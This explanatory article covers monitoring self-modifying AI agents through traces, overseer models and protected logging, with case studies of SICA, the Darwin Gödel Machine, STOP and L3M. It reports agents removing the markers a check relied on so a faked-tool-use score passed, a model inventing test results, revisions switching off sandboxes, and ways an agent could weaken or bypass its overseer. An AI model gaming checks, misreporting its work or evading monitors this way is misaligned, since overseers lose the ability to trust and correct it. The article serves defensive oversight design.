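# Monitoring self-modifying AI agents with execution traces and overseer models, and what it can guarantee

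## Self-modifying agents and the parts they can change

A self-modifying AI agent is a program built around a language model that changes its own code, instructions, tools or stored notes so that it handles later tasks differently. Most published examples write software, and because they are also software, they can repeatedly use the same skill on themselves with little human help. One experiment can last two weeks and produce more text than anyone will read, so builders monitor the agent with a trace and an overseer. The trace is a time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. The overseer is a second language model that reads the trace during a run and can warn the agent or cancel it. How much a builder can expect from either depends on which parts of itself the agent can change.

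Any such agent is built around a language model, which produces text in response to text. The model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its output for a given input. Weights are frozen if they stay the same while the agent modifies itself. A model alone cannot open a file or send a message, so programmers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which consists of the code that calls the model repeatedly, the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can use and the notes it keeps. A tool is code that the model triggers by writing a request in an agreed form. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent can also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of a task and return a result. Between actions, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought.

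*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as self-modification only if it outlasts the current solution and alters how the agent solves later tasks, so editing code is not enough by itself. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test. An agent that learns a reusable procedure and loads it in a later run qualifies, but one that only appends to a log or shortens its context by a fixed rule does not.

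### How SICA improves itself

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe an agent, SICA, that edits its entire Python codebase. They gave the first version tools to open, close and overwrite files, to run shell commands and to do simple calculations. It also had three sub-agents (for coding, for general problem-solving and for reasoning) and an overseer. All of these, the overseer included, were open to revision by the agent. From there the system repeats four steps:

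1. Run the current version on a set of benchmark tasks.
2. Store its results in an archive of all versions so far.
3. Take the version with the best score in the archive and have it study the archive, choose an improvement and write that improvement into its own code.
4. Treat the result as the current version and return to step 1.

In an earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, one fixed agent redesigned another. In SICA, the program that solves the tasks also revises itself, so a better file-editing tool also helps it make the next revision. The hope is that such improvements compound.

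"Best" in step 3 means highest utility, a number that combines success with cost and speed. Write s for the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c for the cost in dollars and t for the time in seconds. The utility is then

U = 0.5 s + 0.25 (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, t/300)).

The cost term reaches zero at $10 per problem. The time term reaches zero at 300 seconds, when the system also cancels the agent. A cancelled attempt keeps half of its utility as partial credit for work done before the timeout.

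The formula gives cost and time together as much weight as correctness. Suppose the agent solves a task for $2 in 120 seconds. It earns 0.5 for the solution, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for cost and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for time, for a total of 0.85. If it fails with the same cost and time, it still earns 0.35. A correct solution that costs $2 but runs into the timeout also earns 0.35, because the timeout halves the score, giving (0.5 + 0.20 + 0) × 0.5. An agent that gave up instantly and spent nothing would score 0.5, about the same as one that solved the task for $10 with a second to spare.

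Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop for 15 iterations at a cost of about $7,000. Most of the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini. On 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the success rate rose from 17% to 53%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures do not indicate what the same loop would achieve with a current model.

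Success rose unevenly and was 38% after four iterations, 27% after eight, 47% after nine and 27% again after thirteen. With only 50 tasks, the standard error for mid-range scores is about seven percentage points, so a change between two successive iterations means little, though the overall rise is too large to be noise. The headline 53% came from iteration 14. The last version scored 51% but was cheaper, averaging $1.70 per problem against $2.20. If the four benchmarks in the run are weighted equally and timeouts are ignored, the last version has the higher utility, which is the measure that steered the loop, at roughly 0.68 against 0.66.

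The agent mostly built itself better tools. It replaced whole-file overwriting with edits to selected passages, and at iteration 9 it wrote a tool that finds where a piece of code defines a given name. Robeyns and colleagues concede that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which mattered more under their short timeout than it would under the usual SWE-bench procedure. A separate run on mathematics and science questions produced little improvement. In that run, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the agent system built around it averaged 76%. The researchers found in the traces that the main agent often just handed the question to the reasoning sub-agent. They also suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

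### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

SICA never touches the weights of its models. Other systems divide up differently, and to compare them one needs a list of what an agent could change in principle. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated October 2026, describe the agent at step t by four components, (Θ, M, T, W):

- Θ is the state on the model's side, above all the weights, including any small add-on sets of weights that the agent loads.
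- M is memory and context: user preferences, summaries of past sessions, retrieved documents, the text now in front of the model.
- T is tools and skills, where a skill is a stored procedure that the agent can call up again.
- W is workflow: how the agent plans, which sub-agent gets which job, when it retries and when it needs approval.

The same content has more or less influence on the agent as it moves between these components. Chen and colleagues give the example of a statement that a user wants the fastest option even if it costs more. On a web page, this is an unverified claim, and in long-term memory it is a preference. As a workflow rule, it can steer many later tasks. In a template for tool requests, it may affect actual purchases, and it can cause trouble there even if nobody wrote anything malicious.

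Chen and colleagues describe an update loop with the same structure as SICA's but more parts. The agent runs and leaves a trace, feedback on the trace yields candidate changes, a selection rule picks one or none, and an update step commits any change selected. Selection depends on an estimate of how useful a change is and on a separate condition that determines whether it is authorised. They insist that evidence of usefulness is not evidence of authorisation. For example, one success shows that a shortcut is useful, but does not authorise its use in every later run. SICA's published algorithm has a utility score to measure usefulness but no authorisation condition.

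Most builders leave the weights alone, and Wei and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Changing the scaffold requires no retraining, and it works with commercial models whose weights the builder cannot access. Another reason, which also matters for monitoring, is that instructions, memory records and code can be read directly and compared line by line, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two sets of weights can take further controlled experiments. Robeyns and colleagues consider watching the agent a strong safeguard only while the weights stay fixed, but for a different reason. They argue that without weight updates the model would have difficulty hiding messages in its chain of thought, though they do not rule it out.

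An agent with frozen weights can still change much of its own behavior. *MOSS* (2026), which describes an agent that rewrites its own source code, argues that because a general programming language can express any program, such an agent can reach every arrangement of prompts, skills, memory formats and workflows, as well as other structures. Wei and colleagues count the code that connects an agent to its model as part of the scaffold, and an agent with write access to that code could presumably switch to a different model without any change to the weights. A change to the scaffold can also lead to a change in the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that separates the two kinds of change, notes that calling a stored skill can either refactor a prompt or start a round of training. Whether the weights stay frozen therefore depends on the permissions and services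 around the agent as well as on the design of its loop.

Five systems compare as follows.

| System | Weights | Memory | Tools | Workflow | What the researchers kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (2025) | Frozen | Archive of versions; context handling | Editing and code search | Prompts, sub-agents, overseer | Utility formula, choice of the editing version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Frozen | Archive of versions; context handling | Finer viewing and editing of files | Repeated attempts, choice of the best | Archive upkeep, choice of parents |
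| Gödel Agent (2024) | Unchanged | Variables of the running program | New functions | Main routine, including the part that revises | Goal, feedback on the task |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Frozen | Persistent memory that the agents built | Any code in the agent | Task-solving and self-revision | Choice of parents, evaluation |
| SIA (2026) | Trained | No separate memory reported | Parsers, diagnostics, search | Prompts, retry rules | The revising model, the task's grader |

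*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system most similar to SICA. It also starts from one coding agent and tests each revision on benchmarks, but it can build on versions other than the best scorer. Every version that still runs and can still edit code enters an archive and keeps some chance of becoming a parent. Versions with high scores and few existing descendants are more likely to be chosen. Over 80 iterations, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, and the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents. The agents could not edit the rule for choosing parents. Some other parts were less well protected, and in a side experiment one agent disabled a check on its own behaviour.

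SICA writes a new version of itself, which the loop then tests, whereas *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent replace functions in the program's memory while the program is running. Yin, Wang and colleagues present the agent as free to rewrite everything, including the routine that does the rewriting, but Robeyns and colleagues describe Gödel Agent's tools as reaching only small parts of the agent. In either case, the design has no pause before a change takes effect, so a builder who wants to inspect the change first has to add one.

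*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows more self-revision than other systems related to SICA, without changing the underlying model. It puts the part that solves tasks and the part that revises the agent into one editable program. On predicting whether conferences accepted given research papers, the median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.71. When the revising part was kept fixed, the median stayed at 0.0. The starting score exaggerates the gain because the first version failed by producing answers in the wrong format, and the lead over a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the task (0.59) was not statistically significant. Builders can learn more from what the agents changed than from how much the score rose. The agents added persistent memory and performance tracking across versions, both of which the first version lacked. These additions also give earlier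 runs new ways to influence later ones.

By contrast, *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) changes an agent's weights as well as its scaffold. A separate model reads the full trace of a task-solving agent and decides whether to rewrite the agent's scaffold or train its model. Training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% through scaffold changes, levelled off, and then reached 70.1% with training. Gains of that size give builders a reason to stop freezing the weights. However, the model that makes the decisions does not change, so SIA is self-modifying as a system but not in the stricter sense that SICA is.

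All this evidence comes from research settings. *MOSS* describes SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents as demonstrations on minimal scaffolds. A production system has a large codebase, live users whose data must survive each change, and no clean benchmark score for choosing which changes to keep.

### Three things a builder may want to guarantee

Making a self-modifying agent safe involves three different aims: seeing what the agent does, stopping harm, and ensuring that the next version is no worse than the current one. The Darwin Gödel Machine addressed each aim separately. It kept a traceable history of every change in an archive, confined each run with sandboxes and time limits, and compared versions on benchmarks.

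Observing an agent's behaviour requires a record of every event that matters, and a person or an overseer model must be able to work out from that record what the agent was doing. Even a complete record does not reverse harm the agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

Preventing harm requires intervening before the damage is done, but the mechanism that intervenes need not understand the agent. SICA's 300-second limit, for example, ends a run regardless of what the agent is doing. Stopping an action may not remove its cause. Chen and colleagues point out that a control can block a tool request without changing the stored note or rule that prompted it. Wei and colleagues note that restoring an earlier version of a robot's code changes its future commands but cannot reverse an injury.

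To say that the next version is no worse is to compare two versions on a stated measure. SICA's loop does not guarantee this even for benchmark scores, since the score fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13. The loop only keeps a poor version from making the next revision, provided that the archive contains a better one. A version can also improve on the stated measure while getting worse on another. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, successive revisions could amplify faults in them. SICA's utility formula has no term for safety or for how easily a person can follow the agent's reasoning, so a revision that damaged either could still be selected to make the next one.

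## Recording and displaying an agent's reasoning, actions and sub-agent calls

Nobody can follow an agent's reasoning unless the system around it writes down enough to reconstruct the run. A trace consists of events, such as a message from the model, a tool call, a tool's reply or the start of a sub-agent. For each event a builder should record at least:

- the time it began and ended, which puts events in order and exposes a stalled run;
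- the agent responsible, and the parent agent that started it, since two sub-agents working at once would otherwise leave one jumbled list;
- the input, meaning everything the model or tool received;
- the output;
- the cost, in money and in tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text);
- the version of the agent's code that was running.

The model's input can be hard to capture. In SICA, Robeyns and colleagues place the agent's open files and a directory listing in the model's context alongside the messages. When the agent edits a file, the system first appends the edit and later merges several edits into a fresh copy of the file. A log of messages alone would not show what was in the model's context when it made a particular decision.

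The code version matters more for a self-modifying agent than for an ordinary one, whose code changes only when a programmer releases an update. SICA wrote its "smart" file editor at iteration 1, gave it new ways of choosing an edit at iteration 3, added a component that tidies its input at iteration 6 and changed its output at iteration 13. The same tool name therefore refers to different code in traces from iterations 2 and 14. Iteration 10 changed how the main agent routes file-editing tasks, so the same task could then produce a different call graph (the tree showing which agent started which sub-agent).

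To explain such a change in behaviour, a reader needs the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. SICA's agent also keeps a change log, which is useful as a statement of what it meant to do but may be incomplete or wrong. A diff calculated from saved files does not depend on the agent's account. Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a catalogue page that reproduces SICA's instructions for users, describes a results folder where each iteration has its own subfolder. This contains the complete agent code needed for a diff, along with the benchmark results, the traces and a log of the improvement step.

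### SICA's display and the OpenTelemetry conventions

While SICA runs, people can open a web page that shows its call graph and event stream. According to Ecosyste.ms, they can click on an event for details, read the overseer's messages and collapse a sub-agent's part of the trace. The overseer model reads a text version of the events, in which long content is shortened to save space in its context.

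The text version is an indented tree. Each agent's number gives its position, so agent 1.2 is a sub-agent of agent 1. The agent's heading line lists its name, identifier, duration, token count, cost and whether it succeeded. The next lines give counts of its messages and tool calls, followed by the events themselves. The printed examples show each message as a time and roughly its first 50 characters, and each tool call as a name, a duration and a status.

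SICA uses its own format, but OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for recording what software does, is developing one that different agents could share. Its traces consist of spans, each a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for recording the creation and running of an agent, and *Gen AI* lists the wider set for models and tools.

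| Information | SICA's printed call graph | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds since the start; durations | Start and end of each span |
| Agent | Name and identifier | Name, identifier, description |
| Parent | Position in the tree | Link to the parent span |
| Input | Not shown | Chat history and instructions, if switched on; tool arguments |
| Output | Start of each message; tool status | Messages, if switched on; tool results |
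| Tokens | One total per agent | Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens |
| Money | Cost per agent | No field |
| Model | Not shown | Model requested, model that replied |
| Code version | Not shown | A label, if the application supplies one |

OpenTelemetry's conventions cover far more than SICA prints, but much of it is optional. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal or other sensitive data, and builders have to turn on message recording themselves. With the default settings, a builder would see which agents ran, for how long and with how many tokens, but none of their reasoning. The model's instructions aren't recorded by default either, although a self-modifying agent may rewrite them between runs.

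The version field can also miss changes to the agent, because the application supplies the label (OpenTelemetry's examples are "1.0.0" and a date). A self-modifying agent can rewrite some of the application's code, so it could change everything else and leave the label the same. A fingerprint computed from the files' contents would change with any edit, provided a program outside the agent computes it. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a fine-tuned model should have a more specific name than the original model, but the model name field would show a change of weights only if someone renamed the model after each round of training.

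The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.41 added reasoning tokens and a span for whole workflows. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reports that this repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release on August 21, 2026. A builder who adopts the conventions now should store their version with each trace, or later software may misread older records.

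### Reading SICA's two example traces

Robeyns and colleagues print two traces in an appendix. In the first, SICA had two answers to a problem, one from its problem-solving sub-agent and one it had derived empirically. The main agent asked a reasoning sub-agent to decide between them. The sub-agent chose the empirical answer, and the main agent submitted it.

The main agent ran for 134.4 seconds, but the "Total Duration" line shows 249.9. SICA adds the sub-agents' 115.5 seconds to the main agent's time, which already includes the time it spent waiting for them. Anyone who compared the total with SICA's 300-second limit would think the run had nearly used up its time, when more than half was left. A display can avoid this by showing the elapsed time for the whole run and the time each agent spent on its own work.

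The other totals are larger than the sum of their parts. The agents listed in the trace used 386,625 tokens and cost $0.637, while the printed totals are 407,766 tokens and $0.712. About a tenth of the recorded cost is therefore not attributed to any listed agent. Robeyns and colleagues do not explain the extra 21,141 tokens and 7.5 cents. They may come from the overseer's own calls, which cost money and belong to no agent in the tree, but this is a guess. Builders who want to use cost to detect unexpected activity should make sure that the parts add up to the total, and should give the overseer its own entry.

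The trace also mislabels a unit. Model providers cache recently processed text and charge less to reuse it, and the trace gives the cached share as "0.57%". This is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 57%, since SICA's average cached share on benchmark problems ranged from 31% to 41%. The error is small, but an overseer that took the figure literally would misjudge how the agent was using its context.

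The second trace records an improvement step. The main agent sent a sub-agent called the archive explorer to study earlier versions and recommend a change. It then had one software developer sub-agent build the recommended tool, DiffSummarizer, and another check it.

| Agent | Started by | Seconds | Messages | Tool calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | – | 617.5 | 5 | 1 | 106,497 | $0.299 |
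| Archive explorer | Main agent | 88.6 | 10 | 7 | 372,576 | $1.205 |
| Reasoning agent A | Archive explorer | 14.8 | 1 | 0 | 81,577 | $0.097 |
| Reasoning agent B | Archive explorer | 5.4 | 1 | 0 | 81,442 | $0.090 |
| Software developer A | Main agent | 331.2 | 22 | 21 | 1,388,672 | $4.341 |
| Software developer B | Main agent | 167.0 | 10 | 9 | 194,915 | $0.390 |

In just over ten minutes, the five sub-agents processed about 2.1 million tokens, and the main agent processed another 106,497. Most of this was repeated text, because a model rereads its whole context at each call. Software developer A, for example, used an average of 63,000 tokens for each of its 22 messages. Even so, reasoning agent A processed 81,577 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, in a single call lasting 14.8 seconds. No one could read that much in that time, so a live display has to shorten the text.

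The shortened version omits some of the most important steps. At 123.1 seconds, software developer A begins a message with "Now that I understand the context better" and runs a shell command. In the next entry, two and a half minutes later, it tests its implementation. It presumably wrote the new tool in between, but none of the code appears. Further down, a line in the printed trace reads "truncated". Comparing the entries on either side with the agent's event counts shows that nine messages and nine tool calls are missing.

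The excerpts can also mislead. Both reasoning agents' messages open with a statement that they had updated two documentation files, but neither agent made a tool call. They may have claimed work they had not done, or they may have been drafting or quoting something, and only the full text would show which. The trace also twice marks a command "Success" when the agent begins its next message by admitting a mistake. The label apparently means only that the tool ran, not that the tests passed.

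Summaries written by people can lose as much information. Robeyns and colleagues say that software developer B's check of the new tool passed "after an initial issue". The excerpts suggest that this agent first tried to run the whole agent program. A command failed after 120.3 seconds, and the agent then tested DiffSummarizer directly. That test seems to have worked, but it is weaker evidence than a successful run of the whole program, because a component can work alone and still fail when the rest of the program calls it. The summary omits the switch to an easier test.

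### What to show people, and when

A builder can store both the full text and summaries of a trace, and has to choose between them only when displaying it. SICA's web page sensibly shows a short entry that expands into the details. Storing the complete input for every call is still difficult, because each input repeats most of the previous one. The earlier OpenTelemetry conventions created a separate event for each message, but Greptime reports that long conversations then produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. The current conventions keep the messages together, either on the span or in a single event for the call.

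People watching a run live can intervene, but this does not scale to a whole experiment. SICA tested 16 versions, including the initial one, on at least 100 problems each. The average problem used about 260,000 tokens, so the total was more than 400 million, not counting the improvement steps. People will read only a small part of this, mostly after the runs have ended. By then they know how each run ended and can compare it with runs of other versions. The comparison can help reveal gradual changes that would be hard to notice in any one run, such as an agent delegating a little more at each iteration.

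Alerts help decide which runs to read. A rule that flags failed tools would have led a reader straight to the 120-second failure in the second trace, but it would have missed the two commands marked "Success" that the agent later apologised for. An alert catches only the problems someone thought to look for, and only if the fields it checks mean what that person assumed. It makes sense for builders to also read some runs that raised no alert, preferably chosen at random, and to read the diff of every version about to replace another. A diff is usually much shorter than the trace of the run that produced it.

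Few studies have measured how well people find faults in agent traces. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) noted that there was little research on how developers use tools to debug multi-agent systems. Debugging these systems is demanding because a reader has to understand each agent's behaviour, tools and memory, and judge whether the agents delegated work and stopped at the right times.

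*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a trace display called VibeTrace with the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, a coding agent. The study recruited 20 people who had used coding agents and used ten traces from real coding sessions, each with a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Based on accuracy and response time, the paper concluded that VibeTrace helped people understand the traces and find errors more effectively and quickly. This is reasonable evidence that layout matters, but it is less informative about oversight. Each trace covered only part of a session and each question told participants what to look for, while someone monitoring a self-modifying agent has to review whole sessions without that guidance.

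*AgentStepper* (2026) reports more mixed results for a debugger that lets developers pause an agent, step through its actions, edit its prompts and tool calls, and see how the code in its repository changes. In a study with twelve participants, the average score for interpreting traces was 64% with conventional tools and 67% with the debugger, a difference too small to mean much in a group of that size. Finding bugs in the agent's own implementation was much harder. Participants succeeded only 17% of the time with conventional tools, and did better with the debugger. This second task is more relevant to self-modifying agents, since every revision can introduce such a bug. The 17% success rate suggests that people can follow what an agent did fairly well and still not find the fault in its code that caused the behavior.

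These studies concern mistakes in fairly ordinary software work. They provide little evidence of how well people would monitor an agent whose messages were deliberately misleading, and the performance of overseer models has to be tested separately.

### What a complete trace still omits

A trace that stores every message and tool result in full still lacks the computation inside the model that never becomes text. Some providers also withhold part of the reasoning that their models do write. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which can be present when the reasoning itself is not. A reader can then see how much reasoning the model did before answering, but not its content. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and much of the case for monitoring depends on whether it does.

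Traces also omit effects on outside systems. When an agent runs a shell command, the trace records the command and any text it returned. But the command might also start a process that continues after the agent has finished, or send a request that changes data on another company's server. Ecosyste.ms reproduces an instruction to always run SICA inside a container because it can execute shell commands. A container partly isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, which limits some of these effects but doesn't record them. To find out what changed, a builder needs evidence from the affected systems, such as a server's access log or a comparison of the files before and after the run.

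Agents can also pass messages to one another without a call that would appear in the call graph, and SICA is designed to do this. In the second trace, the archive explorer opens the description of the current version to decide what to improve, and software developer A later updates a description file and a change log. One version's notes thus influence the next version's plans, although the two agents belong to different runs and neither call graph connects them. The excerpts suggest that software developer B also started another copy of the agent from the shell. If it did, that copy is missing from the call graph too, which shows only a failed shell command.

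A builder can recover such links by logging every file an agent reads or writes and every process it starts, along with the agent's identifier and a fingerprint of the file's contents. Searching for the same fingerprint then shows which agents read what another had written, including agents from later versions. This works for files and processes that the logging covers, but not when an agent leaves a message on an outside website and another agent retrieves it in a different form.

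## Keeping the record and the overseer out of the agent's reach

A trace is only as reliable as the code that writes it, and Robeyns and colleagues describe SICA's oversight mechanisms as "amenable to self-improvement". In the directory tree that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the folders for the overseer, event stream, call graph, web display and benchmarks are all inside base_agent, the code that the agent edits. The program that runs the improvement loop, runner.py, is outside it. The tree does not show which copy of the benchmarks runner.py uses to score a new version, so anyone who reuses SICA should check this before relying on the scores.

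SICA's container does not protect the overseer from the agent, because the overseer runs inside it as a thread of the agent's own program. Under the setup instructions, the container also holds the model providers' API keys as environment variables. The agent can run shell commands there, so it could presumably use a key to call a model directly, and SICA's event stream would then show only the shell command.

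### What SICA's selection rule rewards

SICA's utility formula rewards low cost and speed, but an overseer costs money and interrupts work. Judging by the numbers, the resulting problem seems subtler than the loop eventually removing its overseer.

By default, the overseer reads the trace every 30 seconds and at certain key events. The utility formula and the directory tree don't show whether the cost of a problem includes these calls. If it does, and if the unexplained 7.5 cents in SICA's first printed trace paid for them, deleting the overseer would raise utility by about 0.002, since each dollar of cost lowers it by 0.025. Chance variation in the SWE-bench score alone shifts the average utility by about 0.009, if the four benchmarks count equally. A saving as small as 0.002 would therefore rarely decide which version of the agent makes the next revision.

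Cancellations matter far more, and they can raise utility as well as lower it. If the overseer cancels a hopeless run after 60 seconds and $1, the run still scores 0.425, assuming that the timeout penalty does not apply. The same run scores 0.10 if the overseer lets it time out at a cost of $2. But cancelling lowers the score of a run that would solve its task in 120 seconds for $2 by copying the answer from a file it was not supposed to open. That run scores 0.85 if it finishes and 0.425 if the overseer cancels it after 60 seconds and $1.

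The formula therefore favours an overseer that catches loops and ignores successful cheating. An agent could create such an overseer by editing a few lines of its prompt, without deleting anything. This is an inference from the formula; Robeyns and colleagues did not observe it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent disabled a check on its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its context grew very long, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one published example, the model wrote that six tests had passed, described what each one verified and explained why they finished so quickly, although no test had run. The researchers set the system to revise its agents until they stopped doing this.

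They tested each version on only three SWE-bench tasks because they thought a version that invented tool use on one task would probably do so on the others. A task earned up to one point if its log contained no invented tool use. Only then could it earn up to one more, for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a tool call would copy the markers into its own text, and a function checked that text for them. They instructed the agent not to change the markers.

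The two best results from the system's 150 iterations were versions 96 and 114. Version 96 scored 1.67 and reduced invented tool use. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, one of which deleted a reported tool result if the tool had not run. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool use. The checking function failed to detect this because the agent had removed the markers it relied on from the log.

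The saved diff clearly shows that the new code writes a structured record of the tool's name, input and result where the old code wrote three markers. A comment in the code describes this as a change of format, and a person reading the new log would have lost no information. The change broke only the automatic check, and a reviewer of the diff would have had to know that the check depended on those markers to see the problem. The score did not reflect the problem, and since the Darwin Gödel Machine prefers high scorers as parents, version 114's score would have helped it pass the change on.

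Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it revised itself. They report that agents gamed the score more often without this precaution, but they give no rates. Hiding the functions evidently was not enough. Making them read-only would not have been enough either, because the agent never altered them. The functions failed because their evidence came from code the agent could edit.

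*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own. The starting program had a setting that ran each candidate in a sandbox. The researchers searched 10,000 independent revisions for text that switched the sandbox off or ran code directly, and found it in 0.42% of GPT-4's revisions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. Adding a comment that told the model not to change the setting did not lower the rates. They were 0.46% and 0.17%, a difference small enough to be chance. The reasons given in the models' own comments for bypassing the sandbox included efficiency.

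A text search misses cleverer workarounds and may count harmless code. The models are also too old for their rates to predict what a current one would do. But low rates add up over many revisions. If each revision independently had a 0.42% chance of switching the sandbox off, a run of 150 revisions would have a 47% chance of switching it off at least once.

The loop can also spread such a change once it appears. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce their limits on model calls, most of the first programs still obeyed them, but those that ignored them performed better, so the improver rated them higher. SICA's formula would put the same pressure on a strict overseer, but Zelikman and colleagues observed it in practice.

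### What belongs in the protected part

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This protected part consists of code, data and permissions. For monitoring, it should contain the recorder, the stored log, the overseer, the evaluator that scores new versions of the agent, and the switch that cancels a run. It must also contain whatever starts these programs and grants access to them. Otherwise, the agent could prevent the overseer from running without changing the overseer's code.

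The recorder should capture events at points the agent cannot bypass, such as the interface to the model. A builder can put a relay between the agent and the model provider and give only the relay the provider's API key. The relay saves each request and reply in full before passing it on. Even if the agent rewrites its prompts, context handling or log format, the builder still has a record of what the model received. The saved requests also name the model, so the builder can see if the agent switches to a different one. The relay no longer provides this protection if the agent has its own key, as it does in SICA's container.

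The other place to keep a record outside the agent's reach is the operating system, which can record which processes started, which files they opened and which network connections they made. Comparing this with the record of the model's text would have given the Darwin Gödel Machine a more reliable test for invented tool use. If the text lists six passing tests but the operating system recorded no test process in that interval, the result is invented, whatever format the agent's own log uses. The agent must not have administrator rights, because it could use them to switch the recorder off. The operating system's record can show that something ran, but not that it was a good test.

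The log should be append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. This requires separate credentials for the agent and the recorder, because an agent running under the recorder's account may be able to replace the whole file. Even permission to add entries would let the agent insert false ones. Keeping a copy on a second machine guards against an agent that gains control of the first.

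The overseer needs its own process and credentials, and it should read the protected log instead of a summary prepared by the agent. Its prompt, choice of model and schedule should also be out of the agent's reach. Lengthening the interval between checks from 30 seconds to an hour would effectively disable SICA's overseer for almost any run. The cancel switch must work without relying on the agent's code.

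The same separation is useful for much smaller decisions. Ramp Labs let coding agents decide whether to extend their own token budgets. The agents approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default, and still did so 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. Ramp Labs points out that an agent told to finish a task has no real incentive to stop. Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a separate approver.

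Protecting code from the agent also stops the agent from improving it. A rule against touching the tool log would have blocked version 114's change, but it would also have blocked the logging improvements that led to version 96. A builder can recover some of this ability to improve by letting the agent keep an extra log of its own, or by letting it propose changes to the protected code for a person to review.

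### How L3M enforces the separation

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a scaffold that puts much of this design into practice. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs, so they could prove some properties of the running code itself. They assume that an attacker has taken control of the model through some text it read, and that the model requests whatever the attacker wants. The safeguards therefore do not depend on the agent's intentions.

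A tool call in L3M goes through these steps:

1. A person writes a grant, which lists what the agent may do, such as which folders it may change and which websites it may contact. The agent cannot edit its own grant, and any sub-agent it starts gets a grant no wider than its own.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. A token is a value inside the program that carries a permission and its limits.
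3. The model sees only the tools that its tokens cover. Without a network token, for example, there is no tool for fetching web pages.
4. When the model requests a tool, L3M writes the request to an append-only log before carrying it out. Only L3M writes to this log.
5. The code that performs the operation checks the token's limits again, and L3M logs the result.

L3M logs each request before running the action, so after a crash the log may lack the action's result but will still have the request. If someone rewinds the agent to an earlier point, L3M records the rewind and keeps the history after that point. The log contains nearly all of the model's input, except the short notes that L3M adds for particular models each time it sends a request to the model. Like any trace of tool calls, the log also omits most of what happens inside a shell command.

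L3M's agents can extend themselves by writing new tools. Each tool is a small Lean program that declares which kinds of operation it uses, and L3M rejects any program that uses an undeclared kind. An accepted program runs with the tokens the agent already has, so the agent can gain abilities, such as searching a large codebase in one step, without gaining permissions.

Eisenach and colleagues are careful to separate what they proved from what they assume:

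| Property | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot rewrite logs or grants | The Git token, which never covers any agent's log or grant | Agents with the unrestricted shell |
| File tools stay inside the agent's folders | The text of a file path | Links to other folders, which L3M checks during the run |
| Agents cannot widen their own grants | The grant records that agents can write | Later changes by a person |
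| Tokens match the grant | Their creation when the agent starts | Forgery, which automatic checks on the code are meant to prevent |
| New tools add no permissions | The components that a program names directly | The Lean software that processes the program, and the code that carries out its operations |

The unrestricted shell is the largest gap. An agent that has it could change its own grant with one command, and only a review of that command could stop it. L3M withholds this shell unless a person grants it, and offers a restricted one without network access. Even without the unrestricted shell, confinement depends on trusted software that includes the Linux kernel, Git, the Lean compiler and the model provider's service. Each proof covers a single check. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine an agent, but they have not proved it.

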